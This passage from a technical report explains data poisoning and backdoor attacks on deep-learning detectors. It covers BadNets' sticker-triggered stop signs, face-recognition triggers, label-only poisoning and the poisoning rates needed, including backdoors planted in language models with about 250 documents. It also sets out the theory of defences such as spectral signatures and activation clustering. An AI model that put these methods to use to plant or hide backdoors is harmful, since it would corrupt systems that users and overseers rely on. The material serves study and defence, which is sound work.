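# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on deep-learning detectors: finding poisoned data and what backdoors do to latent space

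## What a detector learns and how its training data can be poisoned

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes or adds training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. A model learns its rules from examples, so anyone who can alter the examples may be able to alter the rules. This report covers detectors, which are models that decide whether something is present, such as malware in a file, a stop sign in a street scene, or forgery in a picture of a face. Some attackers want to make a detector perform worse overall. Others want to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the detector give an output they chose whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input, while behaving normally otherwise.

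Data poisoning is older than deep learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2012, Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that crafted training points could raise the test error of support vector machines, a classical kind of classifier.

### Two parts of a detector

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, describes a model as a feature extractor $\phi$ followed by a classification layer $f$. In a deep network, $\phi$ is usually every layer but the last. It turns an input $x$ into a vector of $d$ numbers, $h = \phi(x)$, called the latent representation, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. For a yes-or-no detector, the classification layer computes $w^\top h + b$ and outputs "present" when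 the result exceeds a threshold. With several classes, it computes one such score per class and picks the highest. Either way, it can only divide latent space with flat boundaries, so training must shape $\phi$ until flat boundaries can separate the classes.

Real latent spaces have many dimensions (even a small image network such as ResNet-32 has 64 just before its final layer), but this example uses two. An invented detector distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs. Its first latent coordinate rises with evidence of a red octagon, and its second rises with evidence of a speed-limit sign. The decision layer outputs "speed limit" whenever the second coordinate is larger. Four stop signs land at (4,1), (6,1), (5,0) and (5,2), and four speed-limit signs land at (0,5), (2,5), (1,4) and (1,6), so the detector classifies all eight correctly.

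Now an attacker adds four stop signs that carry a sticker and the false label "speed limit". The octagon is still visible, so the first coordinate stays around 5. To fit the false label, the second coordinate must be larger, and only the sticker distinguishes these images from ordinary stop signs. Training can therefore fit the label by making $\phi$ add, say, 8 to the second coordinate in response to the sticker. The four images then sit at (4,9), (6,9), (5,8) and (5,10), on the speed-limit side of the boundary. This is a simple example of a backdoor, a shift in latent space that occurs only when the trigger is present and is large enough to cross the boundary. In this example, the shift also leaves the speed-limit class in two clusters. Many defences assume that real backdoors do the same, an assumption known as latent separability, which later attacks were designed to break.

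### Describing a cloud of latent vectors

A few statistical tools recur in nearly every attempt to find such a clump. The mean $\mu$ of a class is the average of its latent vectors. The covariance matrix records how the vectors spread around it:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^\top$$

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix give the variance, or spread, along each coordinate. The off-diagonal entries, the covariances, show whether two coordinates rise and fall together. The clean speed-limit signs have mean (1,5), a variance of 0.5 along each coordinate and zero covariance, so they form a round cloud. Adding the four poisoned images moves the mean to (3,7), where no sample lies, and raises both variances to 4.5 and the covariance to 4.

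The first principal component is the direction in which a cloud of points spreads most. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the poisoned class, the first component is the diagonal (1,1), which points from the clean clump to the poisoned one. The variance is 8.5 along this diagonal and 0.5 at right angles to it. A defender could sort the samples by their position along the diagonal and find the poisoned ones at one end, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

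Half the class is poison here, which flatters the method. If a share $\pi$ of a class is poisoned, and the two clumps have the same shape $\Sigma_0$ but means that differ by a vector $\delta$, the covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

In the example, the variance along the diagonal is $0.5 + 32\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 3.4 when a tenth of the class is poisoned but only 0.8 when a hundredth is. Ordinary classes also vary widely in some directions, such as between signs photographed by day and by night, and this variation can hide a small increase from poisoning.

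The silhouette score measures how well a division into clusters fits the data. For sample $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when a sample is deep inside its own cluster, near 0 on the border between two clusters, and negative when the sample is closer to the other cluster. The poisoned image at (5,8) has $a = 1.61$ and $b = 5.05$, so its score is 0.68. The average over all eight members of the poisoned class is 0.72. But splitting the four clean speed-limit signs into two neighbouring pairs also gives a positive score, 0.17. A positive score alone therefore doesn't prove that a class is poisoned, and a defender has to choose a threshold above which to treat the class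 as suspicious.

### What an attacker may want

Availability poisoning lowers a detector's overall accuracy. The crudest version flips labels at random. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) mislabeled 20% of 8,000 handwritten digits, and the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. A random forest lost less than one percentage point. These are classical models, so the figures do not carry over to deep detectors, but they show two drawbacks of the approach: the attacker must corrupt a lot of data, and anyone who tracks accuracy on a trusted test set will see the drop.

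Targeted poisoning aims to make the detector misclassify chosen inputs, such as a particular malicious file, which the attacker later submits unaltered. An attacker who controls labels can insert similar samples with the wrong label. Without that control, the attack has to work through latent space. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a feature-collision method in which the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images of another class until their latent vectors lie close to that of the chosen input. The decision layer then assigns the whole neighbourhood to that class, so it misclassifies the chosen input.

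A backdoor differs from both in that the attacker acts twice, first altering the training data and later putting the trigger into an input when the detector is in use. Clean accuracy is the detector's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output, the target class. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a small white square on 5% of their training digits and relabelled those digits as zeros. Logistic regression trained on this data classified 98.56% of triggered digits as zeros. Its clean accuracy was 90.10%, slightly higher than the unpoisoned model's, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

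Attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable. Khan and Abusaqer leave out test images that already belong to the target class. The formula in a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, includes them. With ten equally common classes, those images alone would give a harmless model a success rate of about 10%. Ordinary confusion between similar classes would raise it further. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this confusion in networks trained on entirely correct labels, which classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats.

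### The poisoned training set

Let the clean training set be $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$, with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$. The attacker chooses a subset $I_p$ of the samples and replaces each chosen pair with another:

$$D' = \{(x_i,y_i) : i \notin I_p\} \,\cup\, \{(x_i',y_i') : i \in I_p\}$$

The poisoning rate is $\rho = |I_p|/N$. An attacker who adds poisoned samples to $D$ instead of replacing existing ones also increases the total number of samples. In most backdoor attacks $x_i' = T(x_i)$, where $T$ inserts the trigger, and $y_i'$ is the target class. This is called dirty-label poisoning because the labels are false. In clean-label poisoning the input changes but $y_i' = y_i$, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples. The remaining possibility is to leave the input unchanged, so that $x_i'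 = x_i$, and give it a false label.

A low poisoning rate across a whole dataset can mean a much higher rate within one class. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. If 1% of them are clean-label poison, all 500 poisoned images are in the target class and make up 10% of its 5,000 images. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new poison filter, reports both rates for clean-label attacks for this reason. The rate within the target class is the $\pi$ in the covariance formula, and it governs how visible the poison is within that class.

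### Who can do it

The weakest of the three attackers can contribute some of the training data but does not control the training process. Such an attacker can exploit image datasets gathered from the web, because many are distributed only as lists of addresses from which each user downloads the images. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The buyer could not have changed the captions, which are stored in the list itself. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time, and six of the ten datasets they studied have since adopted the integrity checks they recommended. Attackers have, however, targeted detectors that retrain on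 incoming data. NIST records mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and a case in which someone submitted altered samples of one ransomware family to a file-sharing service so that classifiers would misclassify that family.

A second attacker controls only the labels. This could be a crowd worker who annotates images, or the owner of a teacher model whose outputs other people use as labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduced *FLIP*, an attack that plants a backdoor this way even though the trigger never appears in the training set. The attacker first trains models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data, then searches for false labels on clean images that push a new model along the same training path. Dey and Islam reproduced the result on CIFAR-10. After they flipped 1,500 labels, 3% of the total, the model classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger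 as deer, and its clean accuracy fell by about three points.

The third attacker runs the whole training process. This happens when a company without enough computing power pays someone else to train its detector, or downloads a finished one. Cinà and colleagues point out that the customer can still test the model's accuracy, but a backdoor is built to pass that test. Besides poisoning samples, this attacker can edit the finished weights or choose the training objective, which directly influences where triggered inputs land in latent space. In a common intermediate case, the customer downloads a ready-made $\phi$ and trains only a new decision layer on top, so the detector inherits whatever $\phi$ responds to. *AI Data Security* (2025), a US government guide, warns about both compromised data and models trained on it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned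 model files as a present danger for coding agents, and detectors reach users through the same kind of supply chain.

### Where a defender can act

A defender can look for poison in the training set, in the finished model or in the inputs the model receives in use. Cinà and colleagues count six families of defence, but the ones that don't look for poison mostly repair a model or make training less sensitive to bad samples.

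A poison filter flags suspicious training samples so that the defender can delete them and retrain. Its true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags. Because clean samples are much more common, even a small false positive rate can mean many errors. Yang and colleagues report an average true positive rate above 99.5% and a false positive rate below 2% for their filter. At exactly those rates, on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the filter would miss two or three poisoned images and discard 990 clean ones. Losing that many clean images does little harm to training unless they are all of one rare kind.

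Most filters use the latent space of a model already trained on the suspect data, so the poison has helped to shape that space. Dey and Islam measured this effect for flipped labels. They applied the same simple test in different latent spaces, checking whether an image's label agrees with those of its nearest neighbours. They scored the test by the probability that it ranks a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. For dogs relabelled as cats, the test scored 0.546 in the poisoned model's latent space and 0.967 in that of a public image model that had never seen the labels. It scored 0.995 when the same network was trained on correct labels, so the poisoned labels caused the low score, not training on labels in general. A good ranking does not guarantee a safe model. On two of four class pairs, a rival filter ranked the poison better than Dey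 and Islam's filter did, but left more than twice the attack success after retraining.

Model inspection checks whether a trained model contains a backdoor. It doesn't need the training set, so it is the natural choice for a detector that someone else trained, but the defender must search for the effect of an unknown trigger without any examples of it. The two error rates here are calculated over models rather than samples.

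Input screening flags triggered inputs while the detector is running. The attacker has to show the trigger at that point, which helps the defender. But the screen has to decide immediately, and a false positive rate of 1% means a false alarm on one in every hundred ordinary inputs for as long as the detector is in service. If the attacker controlled all of training and the defender never saw the training data, the defender can use only inspection and screening.

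## The traffic-sign detector fooled by a sticker

The stop-sign example above simplifies a real experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), where the attacker runs the whole training process. The customer chooses the network's architecture, so the attacker can't add a separate component to recognise the trigger. The backdoor has to be in the weights of an ordinary network, and Gu and colleagues put it there by poisoning the training set.

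The network was Faster R-CNN, an object detector. Its convolutional layers turn a street scene into a map of features, a second network proposes regions that may contain an object, and fully connected layers assign each region to a class or to the background. The dataset contained 8,612 images of US roads with a box around each traffic sign. The detector classified the signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs.

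Gu and colleagues used three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. They pasted them digitally onto the bottom of signs in the training images. They used the bounding boxes to position and scale the sticker, but could not tilt it to match the angle of the sign. In one version of the attack, they labeled stop signs with the sticker as "speed limit". In the other, they gave a random wrong label to signs of every kind with the sticker. *BadNets* gives no poisoning rate for the traffic signs. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, the attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, and larger shares raised the error on clean digits.

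These are the results, in per cent, for the version that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs:

| Detector | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, stop signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 90.0 | 89.7 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 87.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 88.4 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

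A customer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably accept all three poisoned detectors. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 3.6 to 12 points, which would give the customer a reason to look further if they checked each class and knew what an unpoisoned detector scores.

With random wrong labels, the poisoned detector classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square correctly. Part of that loss occurs because the square hides part of the sign, which lowered even the unpoisoned detector's accuracy by eight points, to 82.0%. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a later paper that repeats this attack, reports a success rate of 99.2%, but this is not comparable with the success rates in the table because it measures the proportion of clean accuracy lost when the trigger is present.

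Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the backdoor can work outside edited images, but not how often it does.

### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

To see what the network had learned, Gu and colleagues compared the last convolutional layer's average activations on clean images with its average activations on images with the sticker. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker didn't change the activations of the other neurons. Unlike their digit network, the traffic-sign network had no filters devoted to the trigger in its first layer. They attribute this to signs appearing at many sizes and angles, so that the network has to learn to recognise the trigger over several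 layers.

On average, the sticker moves the activations along coordinates that ordinary signs hardly use, whereas in the invented example it moved them along the coordinate for speed-limit signs. This is evidence of a trigger recogniser, but only weak evidence for latent separability, because an average over many images can't show whether the individual poisoned images form a separate cluster. The averages also come from a layer well before the final decision, in the detector trained on random wrong labels, which had no single target class for a cluster to appear in.

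### Retraining on Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor survives when a customer downloads the detector and adapts it. They kept its convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean images of Swedish signs in five classes. The backdoor partly survived, as a loss of accuracy on signs with the sticker. The new detector scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, a gap of 13.3 points. The gap was 2.5 points for a detector built the same way from a US model without the backdoor.

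A likely reason is that training changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. The trigger neurons barely activate on clean signs, so training leaves the new weights attached to them near their random starting values. When a sticker appears, those neurons fire and add a more or less random signal to the decision.

An attacker can strengthen this signal before publishing the model. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the sticker and to 68.3% on clean signs. The 25% drop reported in the abstract of *BadNets* comes from this strengthened version. Continued training on clean images of the original classes can remove more of a backdoor. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) tried this on three architectures in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. It removed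 most of the effect, though one network still assigned almost 20% of images with a black square to the target class.

### How few poisoned samples suffice

In Gu and colleagues' work, the attacker controlled all of training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a much weaker attacker, who could add a few images to the training set but couldn't see the rest of the data and didn't know the model. Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

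In their smallest attack, Chen and colleagues added five copies of one person's photograph to the training data, each with slight random noise and another person's name as its label. The system then identified new noisy copies as the wrong person every time, in all ten repetitions. A trigger that works on anyone's face took more images. Adding 57 images of people wearing a certain pair of sunglasses gave an attack success rate of about 90%. The number needed depends heavily on the trigger. When the glasses were made faint in the training images, 57 images were still enough for purple sunglasses, but the success rate for large black-framed glasses was only 7.25%. Results also varied between people when real sunglasses were the trigger, tested on 50 unedited photographs of five volunteers. For two of the volunteers, 40 poisoned images gave complete success, while for the other three even 200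 were not enough.

Chen and colleagues tried two simple ways to find the poisoned images. Counting the images per label failed because the clean dataset was already very uneven, so a few dozen extra images of one person did not stand out. They also removed the 5% of training images farthest from the average of all training images, but this caught none of the poisoned images in either attack they tested. This second test compares only pixels, and in the five-copy attack almost nothing is wrong with the poisoned images except their labels.

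Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of this dataset, but they would be roughly a tenth of the target class if that person had the average 470 or so images before poisoning. This makes it hard to tell from the experiment whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters. In large language models, the number seems to matter more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar threshold for fine-tuning a smaller language model, where fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data.

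An attacker can use fewer poisoned samples if the trigger is strong enough. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single sample can be enough to plant a backdoor, even if the attacker knows only general facts such as the size of the training set and a bound on the length of the input vectors. In their proof for linear classifiers, the length of the poisoned vector has to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the training set. They deliberately left detection out of the analysis, and a simple outlier test would catch a vector far longer than all the others.

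### Why a network learns the trigger so readily

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked out how the two parts trade off in a model simple enough to solve exactly. In terms of traffic signs, clean stop signs are labeled +1 and scatter around a mean $\mu$, while clean speed-limit signs are labeled −1 and scatter around $-\mu$. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of the stop signs, shifts each by $\alpha v$, where $v$ is the trigger's direction and $\alpha$ its strength, and changes its label to −1. The poisoned signs scatter around $\mu+\alpha v$, and all three groups are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$. When $\pi$ is small, it nearly equals the poisoned share of the target class.

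The detector is a single artificial neuron,

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c,$$

which outputs "speed limit" when $f(x)$ is negative. Seddik and Seddik compare two cases. With frozen features, $\beta=0$ and the neuron is a linear classifier. With learned features, the direction $u$ adapts to the data, and they set it to the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger.

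Let $A = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ be the trigger's strength in units of the ordinary scatter. With frozen features, the poison tilts the weights against the trigger direction in proportion to $\pi A$. A triggered stop sign lies a distance $A$ along that direction, so its output falls in proportion to $\pi A^2$. With learned features, the poison also gives the neuron a curvature $\beta$ proportional to $-\pi A^2$. This curvature multiplies the squared feature, which is about $A^2$ for a triggered sign, so the output falls in proportion to $\pi A^4$.

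The fourth power makes rare poison much cheaper. If the attacker can poison only a hundredth as many samples, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger with frozen features but only about 3.2 times stronger with learned ones. As $\pi$ becomes small, the attack success rates approach

$$\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi A^2}{\pi A^2+2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi A^4}{\pi A^4+4}\right)$$

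for frozen and learned features respectively. $S$ is the distance of each class mean from the midpoint between them, again in units of scatter, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take $S=1.5$, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%. With 1% of stop signs poisoned, a 90% success rate requires $A\approx 25$ with frozen features and $A\approx 6$ with learned ones. At 0.01%, the figures are about 251 and 19.

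In this model, the poison hardly changes overall clean accuracy because the target class gains about as much accuracy as the other class loses. In the real traffic-sign detectors, however, the target class lost accuracy.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- There are two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, and the training set is effectively infinite.
- The trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes.
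- The trigger is equally strong in training and in use.
- The learned feature already points at the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the direction as well, its alignment was between roughly 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum.

The theory assumes an infinite training set, in which poisoned samples can only be measured as a share, so it doesn't explain why a fixed number of documents should be enough. Under the theory, if the clean data grow a hundredfold and the number of poisoned samples stays the same, the trigger has to become 3.2 times stronger, but Souly and colleagues didn't need a stronger trigger.

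The experiments support the scaling, with some reservations. On data modelled on handwritten 3s and 8s, with $\pi=0.01$ and $\alpha=1$, the success rate was 97% with learned features and 15% with frozen ones. But these samples were drawn from Gaussians fitted to the images. The frozen model was also worse on clean data (85% against 97%), which the theory doesn't predict. However, Seddik and Seddik found the same advantage for learned features in an ordinary neural network.

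Chen and colleagues' earlier experiments allow a rough check on real faces, because they included a network in which only the last layer learned from the poisoned data. With a faint cartoon pattern as the trigger, that network needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach an attack success rate of 92.70%, while a network trained from scratch reached 95.70% with 230. With a random-noise pattern, the network with frozen features was easier to attack. It reached 99.86% with 11 images, while the network trained from scratch reached 97.43% with 115. The two networks had different architectures, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of freezing, but frozen features evidently don't always protect a model, possibly because they already respond strongly to the trigger.

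### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

An attacker can make the trigger as strong as they like in the training data, but a sticker on a real stop sign can only be so large. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, therefore held the trigger's strength in use fixed and varied only its strength $\alpha$ in training. For a linear classifier trained with squared error, they showed that the learned weight along the trigger direction is approximately

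$$h(\alpha) = \frac{p\,\alpha}{q + r\alpha^2},$$

where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are positive constants set by the data and the poisoning rate. The weight rises at first, peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{q/r}$, and then falls. A very weak trigger leaves little for the model to learn. A very strong one makes the poisoned samples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough, and that small weight then responds too little to the modest sticker on the road.

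This is consistent with Seddik and Seddik. If the trigger has the same strength $\alpha$ in training and in use, its effect on the output is $\alpha h(\alpha) = p\alpha^2/(q+r\alpha^2)$, which keeps rising towards a ceiling as $\alpha$ grows.

The effect already appears in Chen and colleagues' 2017 tables. When 577 training images carried the random-noise pattern, doubling the pattern's strength in those images cut the success rate of a faint test pattern from 27.96% to 6.80%, but slightly raised the success rate of a much stronger one.

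Flynn and colleagues also proved that the most damaging trigger lies in the direction in which clean data vary least, where the classifier has little signal to counteract the change. Seddik and Seddik's formula for $A$ is consistent with this result, because it divides the trigger by the scatter along its direction, so less scatter means a larger $A$. However, they write that triggers in high-variance directions take less effort, which contradicts their formula.

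The proofs again assume two Gaussian classes and a trigger unrelated to the difference between them. They cover only linear and closely related models, which learn no features. To see whether the pattern holds beyond these cases, Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. As the training trigger became stronger, clean accuracy rose, while attack success again peaked at an intermediate strength.

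### Where the poison is visible

Seddik and Seddik's formulas also matter for poison filters. By the covariance formula from the previous section, a small share of poison adds about $\pi A^2$ to the target class's variance along the trigger direction, where the ordinary variance is 1. With frozen features, the same quantity determines attack success. In the example with $S=1.5$, reaching a 90% success rate always adds about 6.3 to this variance, however rare the poison is, so the attacker can't succeed without leaving a large trace in the raw inputs.

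With learned features, the poison adds a variance of only 0.35 to the raw inputs when $\pi$ is 1%, and 0.035 when it is 0.01%. The neuron's squared feature amplifies this effect. Its ordinary variance is 2, and the poison adds about $\pi A^4$, or 12.6, at either poisoning rate. So in this model, learning the trigger also makes the poison easier to see in the network's latent space. This calculation treats the trigger direction as known, but a defender has to find it. Spectral signatures, a poison filter from 2018, uses the direction in which a class's latent vectors spread most.

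## The trace that poisoned images leave in the feature covariance

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed the spectral signatures filter and tested it on CIFAR-10. The attacker can add to the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, but someone else trains the network. In one attack, the attacker turns one pixel grey in pictures of planes, labels the pictures as birds, and adds 250 or 500 of them to the 5,000 real bird images. Other attacks use different pairs of classes, or a small X or L as the trigger.

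The filter has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, compute the latent vector $h_i$ of every image with that label, and subtract the class mean $\mu$.
3. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector $v$, which is the first principal component of the class.
4. Give each image the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((h_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$.
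5. Remove the highest-scoring images from every class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

Squaring matters because the sign of $v$ is arbitrary, so the poison may lie at either end. The factor of 1.5 leaves room for clean images with high scores. Since the defender doesn't know the target class, they remove images from all ten classes. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images discards 7,500 of the 50,500 training images.

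### Why the top direction points at the poison

Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the target class, which earlier sections called $\pi$. The clean latent vectors have mean $\mu_D$ and covariance $\Sigma_D$, the poisoned ones have mean $\mu_W$ and covariance $\Sigma_W$, and $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$. The mean of the whole class is $\mu_D - \varepsilon\Delta$. Measured from there, the clean vectors centre on $\varepsilon\Delta$ and the poisoned ones on $-(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$. The covariance of the class is therefore

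$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\big(\Sigma_D+\varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top\big)+\varepsilon\big(\Sigma_W+(1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top\big).$$

The coefficients of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ add up to $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so

$$\Sigma_F = \bar\Sigma+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

where $\bar\Sigma$ is the average of $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$, weighted by each group's share of the class. This is the covariance formula from the first section, without the assumption that the two clumps have the same shape.

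Now suppose that neither clump has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Tran and colleagues state that the filter can separate them if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The clean and poisoned vectors count as "separate" here if, for some threshold distance from the class mean along $v$, less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean vectors lie beyond the threshold and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned vectors lie within it.

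The proof begins by showing that $v$ points roughly along $\Delta$. The variance along $v$ is the largest of any direction, so it is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$, the amount the poison adds along $\Delta$. It is also at most $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(v\cdot\Delta)^2$. Combining the two gives

$$(v\cdot\Delta)^2 \ge \|\Delta\|^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

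Under the condition, the right-hand side is at least two thirds of $\|\Delta\|^2$, which puts $v$ within about 35 degrees of $\Delta$.

If $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the condition requires $\|\Delta\|^2 = 120$, a distance of about 11. The poison then adds $0.05\times0.95\times120 = 5.7$ to the variance along $\Delta$, where the ordinary variance is at most 1. The two means are at least 9.9 apart along $v$, and a threshold near 5 lies about 4.5 standard deviations from each. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most 5% of either group can be on the wrong side of the threshold. If the groups are Gaussian, fewer than one vector in 100,000 is on the wrong side.

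Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary, and the 6 is best read as a guide. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the same steps guarantee only that at most 17% of the poisoned vectors fall short of the threshold, not 10%. Roughly, the poison has to add six times the largest ordinary variance of the class. If the attacker cuts the poisoned share from 5% to 1%, the squared distance needed rises from 120 to 600 times that variance.

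### The measured trace

Tran and colleagues recorded the three largest singular values of the centred matrix for two classes, with and without poison:

| Images in the class | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

The first singular value rises much more than the others, as it should if the poison adds variance in one direction. The size of the rise also fits the formula. Adding the cars moved the mean of the cat class by 7.34. If there were 500 cars among 5,500 images, that shift is one eleventh of $\Delta$, so $\|\Delta\|$ is about 81 and the poison should add about 539 to the variance. The variance along the first singular direction, calculated by squaring the singular value and dividing by the number of images, is 207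 for the cats alone and 645 with the cars. Subtracting 539 from 645 leaves 106 for ordinary variation, which is plausible because the cats alone vary by up to 207.

With these figures, the proof's sufficient condition requires $\|\Delta\|^2$ to be at least 13,600, but it is only about 6,500. The filter still removed all 500 poisoned car images, so it can work even when $\|\Delta\|^2$ is far below that threshold.

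The results after retraining, with attack success rates in per cent, were:

| Attack | Poisoned images | Success before | Poisoned images missed | Success after | Success with clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes as birds | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Planes as birds | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cars as cats | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cars as cats | 500 | 92.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

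The last column is needed because even a network without a backdoor confuses some classes. In another attack on the cat class, the success rate fell only to 8.3%, but a network trained on clean data had a rate of 8.0%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, even though the filter discards thousands of clean images.

The filter missed the most poisoned images where the backdoor was weakest, and the 57 plane images it missed were too few to plant the backdoor again.

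Tran and colleagues tested whether a class with a lot of natural variety would hide the poison. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added poisoned cars to it. The filter removed every poisoned car in all eight runs.

### Why raw pixels show no such trace

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 1,024 pixels, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. Recolouring one pixel therefore moves the image by a squared distance of at most 3. If 5% of a class carries this one-pixel trigger, it adds at most 0.14 to the variance. Overall brightness changes all 3,072 numbers, and if it varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance in that direction is about 31.

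Poisoned planes also differ from real birds in the rest of the picture, but when Tran and colleagues ran their filter directly on the pixels, the trigger and these other differences together still gave too weak a signal. The signal remained too weak when they kept the trigger in one place by turning off the random flips and shifts usually applied during training.

Training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone can predict the label, an effect that Seddik and Seddik later derived in their single-neuron model. But the choice of direction matters even in latent space. Tran and colleagues found that the lengths of clean and poisoned vectors overlapped substantially, and that projecting the vectors onto a random direction did not separate them.

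### Splitting each class in two

Spectral signatures removes the same number of images from every class, whether or not the class contains poison. Activation clustering, a filter from the same year, is meant to identify which classes are poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues describe it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They train a network on the suspect data and record the last hidden layer's activations for every sample. They group these activations by label and reduce them to ten dimensions within each class using independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the samples vary independently. Then they split each class with 2-means clustering, which places two centres, assigns every sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments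 stop changing.

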